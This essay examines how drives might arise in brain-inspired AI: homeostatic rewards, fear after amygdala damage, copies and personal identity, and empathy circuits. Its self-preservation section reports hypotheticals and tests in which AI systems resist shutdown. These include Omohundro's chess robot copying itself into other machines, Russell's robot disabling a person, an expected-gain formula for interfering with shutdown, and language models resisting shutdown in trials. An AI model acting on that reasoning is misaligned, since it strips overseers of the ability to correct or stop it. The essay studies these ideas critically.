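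The predictions behind these drives can't be ordinary expectations, because an agent that learned from its hunger in the usual way would come to expect hunger and stop looking for food. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, meaning the brain gives them so much weight that it acts to make them true instead of revising them. Other predictions become precise through habit, or because people adopt the goals of their parents and friends. Neither kind always overrides the other, so a hunger striker can refuse food.

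Another reply is that avoiding surprise in the long run requires learning about the world now. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues point out that the formula for expected free energy rewards information gain. An agent that follows this formula will leave a familiar room to explore, even if it makes more errors for a while.

Both replies are necessary, because an agent that sought only information might keep exploring until it starved, while one that only expected to be fed might stay in a dark room as long as there was food in it.

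Sun and Firestone also find it hard to believe that people are doing useful exploration whenever they dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity or read poetry. If defenders can answer that people who ride rollercoasters expect to ride them, the theory can explain any behaviour. Seth and colleagues accept that their approach may not explain rollercoasters or poetry in detail. They call the free energy principle "a framework, not a testable hypothesis", and say that researchers can test specific models built with it, such as models of where people will move their eyes.

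This is a fair defence of the framework as a research tool, but it gives up the claim that the principle alone explains what people want. In another letter in the same debate, Klein argues that a theory of the brain must both match people's behaviour and describe how a real brain, with limited space, speed and energy, produces it. Predictive processing arguably has no satisfying account of this for motivation.

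An engineer could still use the formula for G even if the brain doesn't. But the formula itself supplies only a drive to seek information. If every observation is equally preferred, the preference part is the same for every action, so the agent will act only out of curiosity. The engineer has to add hunger, affection or the desire for praise to the preferences, P̃. An engineer who wants the AI to prefer that people are happy will also face the symbol grounding problem.

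### What active inference adds to reinforcement learning

Wei shows that the preference distribution can be a reward function in another form:

P̃(o) ∝ exp(λR(o))

R is the reward for an observation and λ is the strength of the preference. The agent then tries to maximise:

R + (1/λ) × information gain

One could object that active inference is just reinforcement learning with a curiosity bonus. Even the bonus may seem unnecessary, because an ideal reward-maximiser already seeks useful information.

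The two kinds of agent can still behave differently. On the last day of the holiday, an ideal reward-maximiser will go to the familiar café, since it can never use what it learns about the new one. The active inference agent with mild preferences will go to the new café anyway, because it values information for its own sake. This is closer to human curiosity, but the agent gets a worse meal on average.

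Wei, who works at VERSES, a company that develops active inference, defends the bonus as a shortcut. The comparison involves three planners:

- An ideal planner takes into account everything it might learn later.
- A naive planner learns as it goes, but always plans as if it will learn nothing more.
- An active inference planner plans like the naive one but gets the information bonus.

Wei proves an upper limit on how far each of the last two can fall short of the ideal planner. The limit is lower with the bonus, so the bonus partly makes up for crude planning. But the proof compares worst cases, and it assumes that the agent's preferences are strong enough to keep information from distracting it. A newer version, "sophisticated" active inference, does plan for what it will learn later but still keeps the bonus, and Wei warns that it might therefore gather too much information.

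Wei also cites experiments in which the information part led agents to explore more thoroughly and often to perform better. However, these benefits depend on how programmers approximate the information part. True information gain can't be negative on average, but in one test in *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), a widely used version of the information part was strongly negative, and maximising it would not have encouraged exploration.

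Active inference has recently been applied to the kind of world model LeCun favours, known as JEPA. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) works out what expected free energy would look like in such a model. Apart from a constant, the cost of missing the goal is:

‖z − g‖² / (2σ²)

Here z is the model's summary of the situation it predicts, g is its summary of the goal, and σ is how much deviation from the goal is acceptable. A robot that plans toward a picture already does something similar. But according to the same paper, no current JEPA world model calculates how much an action would reveal about the state of the world. These models have the preference part of active inference without this kind of curiosity. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) includes both the preference part and this curiosity in its world model's objective. Both papers show mathematically how to combine curiosity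 with other goals, but neither derives those goals from prediction.

### Reward as a return to balance

Hunger and thirst are probably the easiest preferences to specify, because the body has a best level for things like water and blood sugar. Homeostasis is the process that keeps such variables near those levels, which are called set points. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use set points to define reward:

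r = D(before) − D(after)

The drive D is the distance between the body's current state and its set point, so anything that brings the body closer is rewarding.

Suppose an animal's blood sugar has a set point of 100 and is now 70, and each meal raises it by 20. The first meal reduces the distance from the set point from 30 to 10, so the reward is 20. The second takes the animal to 110, which is as far from the set point as 90, so the reward is 0. The reward for a third meal is −20. The same food can be rewarding, worthless or unpleasant without any change in the reward function.

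Keramati and Gutkin also give a more general formula for several needs:

D = ( Σ |h* − h|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Here h is the level of one variable, h* is its set point, and the sum covers all the variables. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive from a single need is the square of its distance from the set point. The animal at 70 now gets a reward of 900 − 100 = 800 from its first meal, while an animal at 80 gets only 400, so hungrier animals value food more. If the animal at 70 is also 30 units short of water, the reward for the same meal falls to about 367. Keramati and Gutkin similarly remark that people don't play chess on an empty stomach.

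This theory is closely connected to active inference. Keramati and Gutkin note that the drive can be equivalent to surprise, −ln p(h), where p(h) is the probability of finding the animal in state h. If p is a bell curve centered on the set point, surprise is a constant plus a multiple of the squared distance from the set point. The farther the animal is from the set point, the less it expects to be in that state.

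They also prove that collecting reward and staying healthy are the same goal, provided the animal discounts the future. If a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ as much as one now, the rewards add up to:

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of later drives)

The animal can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping later drives low. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the first drive minus the last, so an animal that nearly starved all week and recovered on Sunday would earn the same total reward as one that ate every day.

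The theory can explain behaviour that keeps a need from arising. In one experiment, animals received alcohol after a signal, and the alcohol lowered their body temperature. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response because it reduced the total deviation from the set point.

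Simulated agents also learned to avoid dangerous extremes without experiencing them. Keramati and Gutkin started 100,000 agents 30 units from the set point and let each take 1,500 steps. None got more than 61 units from the set point. An agent moving at random tends to turn back before it goes very far, and each step in the wrong direction makes it less likely to repeat that step. The agents had no concept of death, which matters for whether such an AI would fear it.

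Rewards of this kind can also go wrong. Digestion is slow, so an animal has to estimate from taste and smell how much a food will help. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals like saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. A robot could make a similar mistake if it estimated its charge from a broken charger's indicator light.

### Later homeostatic agents

Naoto Yoshida has built several artificial agents on this principle. In Yoshida's 2018 experiments, agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable, including when they had to rely on visual input. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several definitions of reward and found that defining it as the change in drive worked best.

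*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews research on homeostatic reinforcement learning. In one simulation, agents learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food, although movement itself was not rewarded. Dulberg and colleagues found that an agent with a separate learner for each need coped better with complex environments. The review also cites a use of the method on a real robot.

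These experiments are small compared with the training of today's large AI models. For example, Yoshida (2025) used a simple choice task with changing payoffs to test whether an agent with memory could use its bodily signals to keep track of what had recently been rewarding. The experiments show that a few bodily needs can produce quite varied behaviour, but not that anything like ambition or friendship would follow.

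According to the 2025 review, homeostatic agents don't rely on a reward system defined outside their bodies. This is true once the agent is running, but someone still has to choose the variables it regulates and their set points. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that changing the set point can make an agent switch suddenly to different behaviour in the same environment.

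A brain-inspired AI could therefore keep the mechanism behind hunger and use it to regulate battery charge or chip temperature. The review suggests extending the method to social needs, since some circuits in the hypothalamus seem to work similarly, tracking how much company an animal has had. An engineer could give an AI a set point for conversation so that it would look for people when it had been alone too long, though it would have no reason to care whether they enjoyed the conversation.

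### Machines with vulnerable bodies

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue that robots should have needs of their own. They object that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. In their view, an intelligent agent's overall goal in an unpredictable world should be to preserve itself.

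Man and Damasio propose building robots from soft materials full of sensors. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, such a robot could detect a cut in its skin that threatened the parts inside and start repairing the cut. Its representation of its own condition would be the machine equivalent of a feeling. They expect the robot to find its own ways to survive, so that "basic goals and values would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed."

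*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) defines an agent as vulnerable if a poor internal state makes it worse at looking after itself. For example, a robot that moves more slowly as its battery runs down will find it harder to reach the charger. A robot that merely tries to keep a number called "energy" near 100 isn't vulnerable in this sense.

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a simple version of the idea in software. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and made the digits affect its learning rate, which is how much it changes after each example. The digits 0 to 4 lowered the rate and 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, the network could accept or reject the effect of the digit it had just seen. It decided by simulating itself with and without the change and checking which version did better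 on recent examples.

The researchers then kept swapping the labels of pairs of digits, so that, for example, pictures of zeros counted as nines. When the labels never changed, a network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate. The self-regulating network was only slightly worse with up to about 10 swaps in each pass through the data. With 500 swaps, or one for every 100 digits, the constant network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network continued to improve. When a period of rapid change ended, the self-regulating network tended to keep its high learning rate, which may have hurt its accuracy afterwards.

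This is good evidence that a network should adjust its learning rate when its environment is changing, but weak evidence that vulnerability helps, because the other networks had learning rates that were constant or changed at random. A network that could set its learning rate to the best value, with no digits to accept or reject, might have done just as well. In the published pseudocode, the network's own guess also determines the proposed change, which the network tests before accepting, so a wrong guess does it little direct harm. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two fairly simple sets of images and didn't compare their method with standard ways of adapting the learning rate.

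A robot that wants to survive could be dangerous. Man and Damasio think it would be safe if it could also know about the feelings of others. They suggest that robots follow two rules, to feel good and to feel empathy, and argue that an "obligatory link" between a robot's feelings and those of others would make it ethical and sociable. The Science News article calls this a bit optimistic.

Knowing about other people's feelings isn't enough, as the sociopaths Byrnes describes show. The obligatory link is more promising, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes simulated agents whose needs depend on a partner's. But engineers would have to build this link into a robot as a separate drive and decide how strong to make it, because it wouldn't follow from the robot's need to survive. If a low battery produced a drive of 10 and a person's distress produced a drive of 2,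 the robot would usually recharge first.

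## Fear of death and self-preservation in minds that can be copied

A robot that recharges when its battery runs low is looking after itself, but few people would call that a fear of death. In people, the fear seems to have at least three parts:

- innate reactions to immediate threats, such as pain, suffocation or a charging animal;
- the learned idea that one will someday stop existing;
- attachment to people and plans, which makes the end something to regret.

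An AI could panic at immediate danger without ever worrying about death, or the reverse. The two reactions can occur separately in people. A toddler who can't breathe will panic even though she has no idea what death is, and her father may lie awake in perfect safety, worrying about who would raise her if he died.

### Fear after damage to the amygdala

The best evidence that the parts of fear can be separated in this way comes from SM, the patient without a working amygdala. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes the researchers' attempts to frighten her. SM had told them for years that she hated snakes, but when they took her to a pet shop, she held one for more than three minutes and asked 15 times to touch larger snakes that an employee had warned her could bite. She never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from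 0 to 10. In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark and scared one of the monsters by poking it in the head.

She also scored near the bottom on eight questionnaires about fear, which covered dying as well as phobias and public speaking, even though people had threatened her with a knife and with a gun, and an act of domestic violence had nearly killed her. She was upset and angry about these events, but in many of them she showed no desperation or urgency. Her IQ is normal, and she understood that other people would find the researchers' films frightening, so someone can evidently understand danger and still have almost no fear of it.

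SM has great difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid them, which probably helps explain why her life has been in danger so often. Her intelligence hasn't made up for the missing fear.

Feinstein and colleagues predicted that threats from inside the body would still frighten SM, a woman with amygdala damage, because her brainstem and hypothalamus were intact. They later tested this by asking SM and two other women with amygdala damage to take one breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly feels like suffocating. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), SM cried for help within seconds. All three patients panicked, compared with only 3 of 12 healthy participants. Many of the healthy participants started sweating before they inhaled the gas, but the patients were calm until they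 breathed it in.

Jarrett (2013), in *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala*, adds that ordinary air had no such effect, and that the patients panicked again when they repeated the procedure with carbon dioxide. Knowing that they had survived it once didn't stop the panic.

A later experiment suggests that feeling breathless is important. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) gave two of the patients, identical twins, a drug similar to adrenaline. One twin felt breathless and had a panic attack. The other felt her heart pounding but no breathlessness, and she became anxious without panicking. Khalsa and colleagues also list fear of dying among the patients' earlier reactions to carbon dioxide. *Chronic immobilization stress occludes in vivo cortical activation in an animal model* describes one hypothesis, that the gas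 triggers an alarm that evolved to detect suffocation.

These results fit Byrnes's division of the brain well. SM seems to have lost the learned connection between seeing a knife and the fear reaction, while keeping the circuits that produce it. But the results come from three women with the same rare disease. Jarrett also asks how people who almost never feel fear could know that panic was the right word for what they felt.

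SM's case suggests that an engineer trying to copy self-preservation would find separate alarms for suffocation, pain and hunger, and a learning system that connects them to the outside world. Some writers instead treat self-preservation as a single drive. Waser's *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System*, for example, describes hunger, thirst, pain and fear as bodily expressions of it.

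### What a mind without a body would lose

Even if engineers copied the brain's suffocation alarm perfectly, the drive would be lost in an AI in a data centre, because the AI has no blood in which carbon dioxide could build up and trigger the alarm. If they connected the alarm to the power supply instead, the drive would be distorted, and the AI might panic whenever the voltage dropped, even if its memory was safe.

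Fear of outside threats would probably disappear too, even if the AI had cameras and a copy of the amygdala. If the AI had no pain, suffocation alarm or other innate reaction to danger, the predictor that Byrnes places in the amygdala would have nothing to learn from, so the word "deletion" could never come to frighten the AI the way the word "spider" frightens a child.

An AI without a body would still have the idea of death. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Fisher argues that an AI with a sense of time could work out that it will someday cease to exist, because no number of backups can last forever. He thinks this awareness follows from high intelligence, but that fear also requires feelings, and gives the example of his vacuum cleaner, which returns to its charger without any sign of panic.

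An AI would keep human attachments only if it kept the drives behind them. If it loved discovery, it would have a reason to regret missing next year's discoveries, but without social drives it wouldn't regret losing anyone's company. Fisher suggests giving AI some reasons to live, such as pleasure in learning or in other people's company, to keep it from concluding that staying alive isn't worth the effort.

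By default, an AI without a body would know about death but have little or no innate fear of it. If it had learned to act from human examples, it might still beg for its life out of habit.

### How self-preservation returns without fear

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently advanced AI will protect itself whatever its design, unless its designers explicitly counteract this tendency. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explains that the robot will try to stop people from turning it off because it would then play no more chess.

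The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot that fetches coffee. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he responds to LeCun's view that machines would have no self-preservation instinct because nobody would build one into them. Russell replies that a robot with any goal has a reason to keep operating, since "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

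Russell also describes a toy version of the problem, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot can first press a button that disables the person. Suppose the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is p. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it should press the button even if p is tiny. If pressing the button reduced the reward by c, the robot should press it only if p was greater than c. Russell's conclusion is correct for the robot he describes, but it depends on the robot losing no reward for disabling a person.

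We can generalise this calculation. Suppose an AI will be off with probability g if it does nothing and with a lower probability f if it interferes. Then:

gain from interfering = (g − f) × (U − P)

Let U be how well the AI's goals will be met if it stays on, and P how well they will be met if it is off. If U is 10, P is 4, and interfering lowers the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%, the AI's expected gain from interfering is 0.4 × (10 − 4) = 2.4. If P is greater than U, the gain is negative and the AI should try to get itself switched off. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of this result.

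Like other cases of instrumental convergence, self-preservation requires goals that concern the future. The AI also has to expect its absence to make a difference. If another robot will bring the coffee just as quickly, U and P in the formula are equal.

Researchers can weaken self-preservation by training agents not to prefer a longer life to a shorter one. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents this way while also teaching them to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. If such an agent could press a button to extend its life from two steps to five, it would press it about half the time. The drawback is that it would miss the extra coins whenever it didn't press the button, even if there were thousands.

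Thorstad also objects that an AI may have many goals, some of which may conflict with self-preservation. A robot that wants to fetch coffee and also respect people's wishes might lose more by disabling someone than by being switched off. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is going wrong, which should lower the robot's estimate of U. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

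This is a good objection to the claim that self-preservation follows from merely having goals. It is less reassuring about the AI that Byrnes expects by default, which would have no innate concern for what people want and might treat the request as evidence about the person's plans rather than a reason to obey.

Krakovna and Kramar argue that an AI in a situation unlike any in its training would probably avoid shutdown. They assume that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For example, an AI that plans far ahead might be able to shut down or remain in any of nine other states. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the most rewarding, it will choose shutdown only one time in ten. Thorstad replies that the assumption is implausible, because today's AI systems generalise from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal an ordinary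 snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. An AI could similarly learn to accept shutdown in new situations if its training included enough examples.

### What deletion destroys

Copying changes P, the value of the world after shutdown. Suppose an AI is designing solar cells and contributes 10 units an hour to that goal, with 1,000 hours of work left. The table shows how much would be lost by deleting it in three situations.

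| Situation | What is lost for good | Cost to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone restores an hour-old backup after a two-hour delay | One hour of memories and learning | 30 units |
| An identical duplicate is already running and also contributes 10 units an hour | Whatever the deleted copy experienced after the two separated | Up to 10,000 units |
| A different AI with the same goal takes over at the same speed | The deleted AI's memories, personality and attachments | None |

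In the first situation, the AI loses one hour's work and two hours to waiting, assuming someone restores the backup. If there is a 5% chance that nobody will, the expected loss rises from 30 units to about 529. Fisher similarly suggests that, instead of death, an AI might fear not being properly backed up or not being turned on again. He calls proper backup mainly an engineering problem and being turned on again mainly a matter of trust.

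A running duplicate can give an AI less reason to accept deletion than a backup does, because the backup would take over the deleted AI's work, while the duplicate already has its own. If two copies get twice as much done as one, deleting either loses up to 10,000 units of work, unless someone makes a replacement. If one copy could finish the project just as quickly alone, deleting the other loses no work.

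In the third situation, almost everything that a person would recognise as the AI's self disappears, but its goal is no less likely to be achieved. If its successor worked faster, the AI should even want to be replaced. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal may decide to destroy itself. But if the successor had a different goal, the AI would have a strong reason to resist.

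All of this assumes that the AI wants better solar cells to exist, whoever designs them. If it wants to design them itself, neither a duplicate nor a successor will satisfy it. An AI with a human desire for admiration might have this problem, because praise for its duplicate isn't praise for it. (Whether it would care about the duplicate for the duplicate's own sake is a question about kin altruism.)

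An AI that expects deletion can therefore protect its goal without preventing the deletion, by making copies of itself, which raises P. Omohundro predicted that even the chess robot would break into other machines to copy itself. Giving an AI reliable backups might remove one of its reasons to make secret copies, though it could still make more copies to do more work.

Most of these differences would not affect innate fear. If an AI had a working suffocation alarm and something triggered it, even a harmless fault, the AI would panic despite having a perfect backup, much as the patients panicked the second time they inhaled carbon dioxide. But if an operator silently paused the AI and then deleted it, the alarm would not go off, even if no copy existed, so an AI with only innate fear might be indifferent to its permanent destruction.

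The AI could also have trouble learning what to fear. If someone deletes it and restores it from an hour-old backup, it won't remember the deletion, so its predictor can't learn from the experience. The AI would neither become more afraid of deletion nor learn that it is usually restored. A running duplicate could learn from seeing its copy deleted, but only if the sight triggered some innate reaction.

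### Short-lived copies and personal identity

Suppose an employer copies an emulated worker for an afternoon's task and then deletes the copy. In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Robin Hanson, a social scientist who writes about a future economy of emulations, describes two attitudes the copy could take. It might see itself as a short-lived creature and hate this, or it might see itself as part of a larger creature that won't remember this part. Hanson expects emulations to take the second attitude because it helps them get along.

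This prediction could be right about emulations' behaviour even if the attitude is mistaken. An employer would have little use for a worker whose copies despaired, and could copy someone more relaxed. Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2016), adds that even poor emulations need not suffer pain, sickness or "sudden unexpected death". But an emulation would still have the human alarm circuits, so it might need a calm and painless ending as well as the right philosophy.

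Whether the copy would be making a mistake depends on which theory of personal identity is correct. On one view, a person continues only as long as a particular body or physical process does. The copy would then die at the end of the afternoon, and restoring a backup would create someone new. Oddly, this view also implies that moving a program to another computer might kill it.

On another view, a person continues through memories, intentions and character. Losing the hour since the last backup would then be like forgetting an evening, which people don't usually regard as death. This view is harder to apply to duplicates, because each is equally connected to the original worker, but they are two different people and so can't both be the same person as the original.

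Hanson's copy also differs from someone who forgets an evening. The person who forgets lived through the evening and wakes up the next morning, whereas the worker who continues after the copy ends never lived through the copy's afternoon. Anyone who thinks this difference matters will say the copy is a separate person whose life is ending, even if it has lived for only a few hours.

A defender of Hanson's view could reply that survival is a matter of degree. If what matters is how much of a person's memory and character continues, the copy loses very little, since almost everything about it continues in the other worker. This is convincing for a copy that lasts an afternoon, but less so for one that lasts ten years and makes its own friends.

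Fisher proposes avoiding the problem by designing AI as a single individual with many running instances that all share their experiences. Deleting an instance that had already shared its recent experiences would lose almost nothing. This seems easier to build into an AI than into an emulation, which would start with a human sense of being one person in one place. But the AI would have to act as though it were a single individual, and whether it did would depend on its drives as well as on what philosophers would say about it.

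### Language models that resist shutdown

Some language models already resist shutdown in tests. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found resistance in 88% to 95% of trials with the three most capable of the 13 models they tested, but that DeepMind researchers had eliminated it in three leading models in 2025 by giving clearer instructions.

The dispute is about whether the models were protecting themselves or following muddled instructions, since they were told to finish a series of maths problems and then warned that continuing would shut them down. The models also stopped resisting when the DeepMind researchers told them that a more capable system would replace them. We would expect the opposite from an innate fear of death, but the result could fit either clearer instructions or an AI that cares only about its task.

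Researchers could separate these explanations by giving equally clear instructions in two cases and varying only whether another model would finish the problems. A model that had only been confused should accept shutdown in both cases. One that wanted the problems solved should resist more when no other model would solve them, and one that wanted to survive for its own sake should resist in both cases.

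## Empathy, compassion and spite

An AI that accepted its own shutdown could still be indifferent to what happened to people. Whether it cared would depend partly on what kind of empathy it had. Suppose a colleague comes back from a meeting looking pale:

- You may work out that she is upset, which is cognitive empathy.
- You may feel a knot in your own stomach, which is affective empathy.
- You may want her to feel better, which is compassion.

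Recognizing what someone feels, sharing that feeling and wanting the person to do well can each occur without the others. A con man reads feelings well and uses them against his victims. A baby who cries because another baby is crying shares the distress but does nothing about it. A surgeon may badly want a patient to recover without sharing the patient's pain.

### Understanding without caring

A capable learner will probably gain cognitive empathy whatever its goals, because what people do depends on what they feel. An AI that sells insurance will sell more if it can tell when a customer is anxious, and it can learn from every wrong guess.

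Researchers disagree about whether caring would come with this understanding. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that empathy arises by default from the way mammalian brains work, so evolution didn't have to add it for its social benefits. On this view, a brain has similar feelings about similar situations. "I am happy" resembles "she is happy", so an animal that finds its own happiness motivating will find another animal's somewhat motivating too.

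Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains often learn to feel quite differently about situations with a lot in common. In *Social drives 1*, his 2025 essay on Sympathy Reward, he adds that a desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward. Suppose a robot values a full battery at 1 unit and, because of the resemblance, also values another robot's full battery at 1 unit. When it watches the other robot charge, it gets no reward, so its estimate was too high by 1. If it corrects a tenth of the remaining error each time, the value falls to about 0.12 after 20 sightings and continues toward zero. The same learning makes it better at predicting what the other robot will do.

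I find this convincing for an AI that keeps learning from reward. An AI whose training ended early might keep some accidental concern for others, and one that imitates people might act kindly out of habit.

### The circuit for compassion and spite

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a circuit that would keep learning from removing this concern. Suppose Zoe walks into your office looking stressed. According to Byrnes, this is what happens next:

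1. Innate detectors for faces and voices turn on your brain's signal for thinking of another person. Your eyes turn toward her, and your cortex starts thinking about her.
2. For a fraction of a second, that signal withdraws attention from your own body. The part of your cortex that represents feelings no longer has to match your own heartbeat and stomach, so it settles on whatever feeling fits the rest of your thoughts. Since you are thinking about Zoe, it represents stress.
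3. A predictor reads this pattern. It has learned from your own life that your body is usually stressed when your cortex represents stress, so it reports stress now.
4. The steering subsystem combines the two signals. You are thinking of someone else, and the predictor reports an unpleasant feeling, so the circuit treats the feeling as hers.
5. Another signal, which represents whether Zoe is a friend or an enemy, determines whether her displeasure feels bad or good to you.

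The predictor learns only while you are paying attention to your own body. Otherwise, Zoe's visit would teach it that the pattern was a false alarm, and it would gradually stop responding to other people's feelings, much as the robot stopped valuing the other robot's battery.

We can write a simplified version of the circuit as a formula:

r = c × f × a × p

Here c is 1 if you are thinking of another person and 0 if you aren't, and p is how much pleasure the person seems to feel, which is negative for displeasure. The value of f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how important the encounter feels. (Byrnes thinks the last factor does more than multiply, because a very intense encounter can be unpleasant in itself.) The table uses invented numbers to show your reward when each of three people seems unhappy, with p = −2.

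| Person | f | a | Your reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly neighbour | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Friendly boss | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Rival | −1 | 3 | +6 |

The same circuit makes you wince at your boss's bad news and enjoy hearing your rival's. If the circuit responds while the other person is thinking about you, as during eye contact, it rewards you for being liked. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward.

Byrnes distinguishes Zoe's stress from the stress she causes you. If she is a tyrannical boss, a different predictor will learn that her visits are bad for you, and it may respond even when she is cheerful. The steering subsystem can receive both signals at once.

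The circuit involves very little shared feeling. A brief association between Zoe and stress is enough to trigger it, so you don't have to imagine being her. The circuit also responds only to feelings. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, your steering subsystem can't react to that, because it contains no concept of a saxophone.

Byrnes mostly leaves open how the brain decides who is a friend. He suggests that it gradually comes to treat people as friends if you associate them with good things, such as food when you are hungry. An AI with this rule might come to treat an engineer who kept interrupting its work as an enemy, and then enjoy it when things go badly for her.

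### Evidence from rats and people

Byrnes is less sure of this circuit than of the innate detectors and predictors it uses. He feels fairly good about the shift of attention and the way the predictor reads other people's feelings, but calls the last part of the circuit, which turns those feelings into compassion or spite, speculative and oversimplified. He doesn't know where the neurons for friend and enemy are, but guesses that they are two groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. The latest version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, from May 2026, is still a preprint.

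He cites two experiments on rats. In Márquez and colleagues (2015), rats chose between the arms of a T-shaped maze in a way that helped another rat. Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats would release another rat from a restraint, but only when they felt friendly toward it. These results are good evidence that rats can help each other flexibly, and the second is what we would expect if something like f affects whether they help.

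However, Byrnes points out that neither result requires his circuit. Rats might squeak a particular way when happy, and other rats might find that squeak rewarding, which would take only a simple sound detector. He also knows of no evidence on whether rats will go out of their way to harm a rat they hate, beyond their inborn threats and attacks. The rat experiments therefore support his theory of compassion more than his theory of spite.

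According to the Association for Psychological Science, infants' pupils shrink both when they help someone and when they watch someone else help. This suggests that they care about the suffering ending, regardless of who ends it. Sympathy Reward likewise depends on how the other person feels and not on who is responsible. But pupil size is an indirect measure, and the infants may simply have relaxed once there was no longer a problem to watch.

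Wang and colleagues offer a rival explanation of schadenfreude, or pleasure in someone's misfortune. According to The Psychologist, they propose that people temporarily dehumanise the victim and lose the motivation to detect the victim's mind. In Byrnes's circuit, however, you have to recognise that your enemy is suffering in order to enjoy it. Complete dehumanisation would make c equal to 0, so the misfortune would produce neither sympathy nor pleasure.

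If Byrnes is right, preventing spite would only require never letting f become negative, but if Wang and colleagues are right, engineers would also have to make sure that the AI kept noticing people's minds.

### Agents that share a partner's hunger

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested whether noticing another's need is enough to produce help. They based their simplest simulation on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, can eat food or pass it to a partner, who can't act. Each is either well fed or hungry. A well-fed agent that gets no food has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step, and the run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps.

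The researchers compared four kinds of possessor. One had no information about the partner's hunger and no concern for it. Another could observe the hunger. For a third, the partner's hunger was part of its own drive, though it couldn't observe it directly. The last had both. When the two agents' needs were coupled, the possessor's drive was:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

An agent's own drive is about 0.05 when it is well fed and 3.0 when it is hungry. Suppose the possessor is well fed and the partner is hungry. We can calculate the possessor's average drive one step later, where lower is better:

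| Possessor's concern | If it eats | If it passes the food |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own hunger | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Its own hunger and half of its partner's | 1.55 | 0.37 |

A possessor that cares only about its own hunger should eat, even if it can see that its partner is starving. A coupled possessor should pass the food if only its partner is hungry. If both are hungry, it should eat first, because its partner's hunger counts only half as much as its own.

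The simulated agents behaved much as this calculation predicts. Possessors that could only observe their partner's hunger didn't learn to help, even though the partner's starvation ended the run for both. The reward included no penalty for ending a run. Coupled possessors did learn to help. Those that couldn't observe the hunger passed food very often, just in case, while those that could were more likely to pass it when their partner needed it.

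The pattern was the same when the possessor had to carry the food along a corridor, and when two agents moved around an open field where either could have an accident and need feeding.

Yoshida and Man then made the task harder by hiding the partner's energy level. The possessor saw only an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network produced from the partner's energy. Both agents had the same network, so the possessor could learn what its own expressions meant and apply this to its partner, much as Byrnes's predictor learns from your feelings and then infers Zoe's. The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived in the corridor over 20 runs.

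| Possessor | With a trained decoder | With an untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the expression, not coupled | 356 | 368 |
| Coupled, doesn't otherwise see the expression | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled and sees the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |

Training clearly helped the possessors that were both coupled and able to see the expression. For those that were only coupled, the results varied too much between runs to tell whether training helped. Yoshida and Man didn't expect an untrained decoder to help at all, and they say the result needs more study.

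The researchers measured behaviour, and we know the motive behind it only because they built it into the reward. The experiments show that such a motive is enough to produce help, but information about a partner's hunger is not. They don't show that the motive would develop by itself. Reading the partner was also unusually easy because both agents expressed hunger in the same way. An AI without a face couldn't learn what a human grimace means by studying its own expressions.

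Another approach, self-other overlap fine-tuning, aims to make a language model less deceptive by training it to represent itself and others in similar ways. If it works, the change in behaviour could have more than one cause. The model might have lost a distinction it needs to lie, without gaining any wish for people to do well. Researchers could test for that wish by giving the model chances to help someone when doing so would set back its own task.

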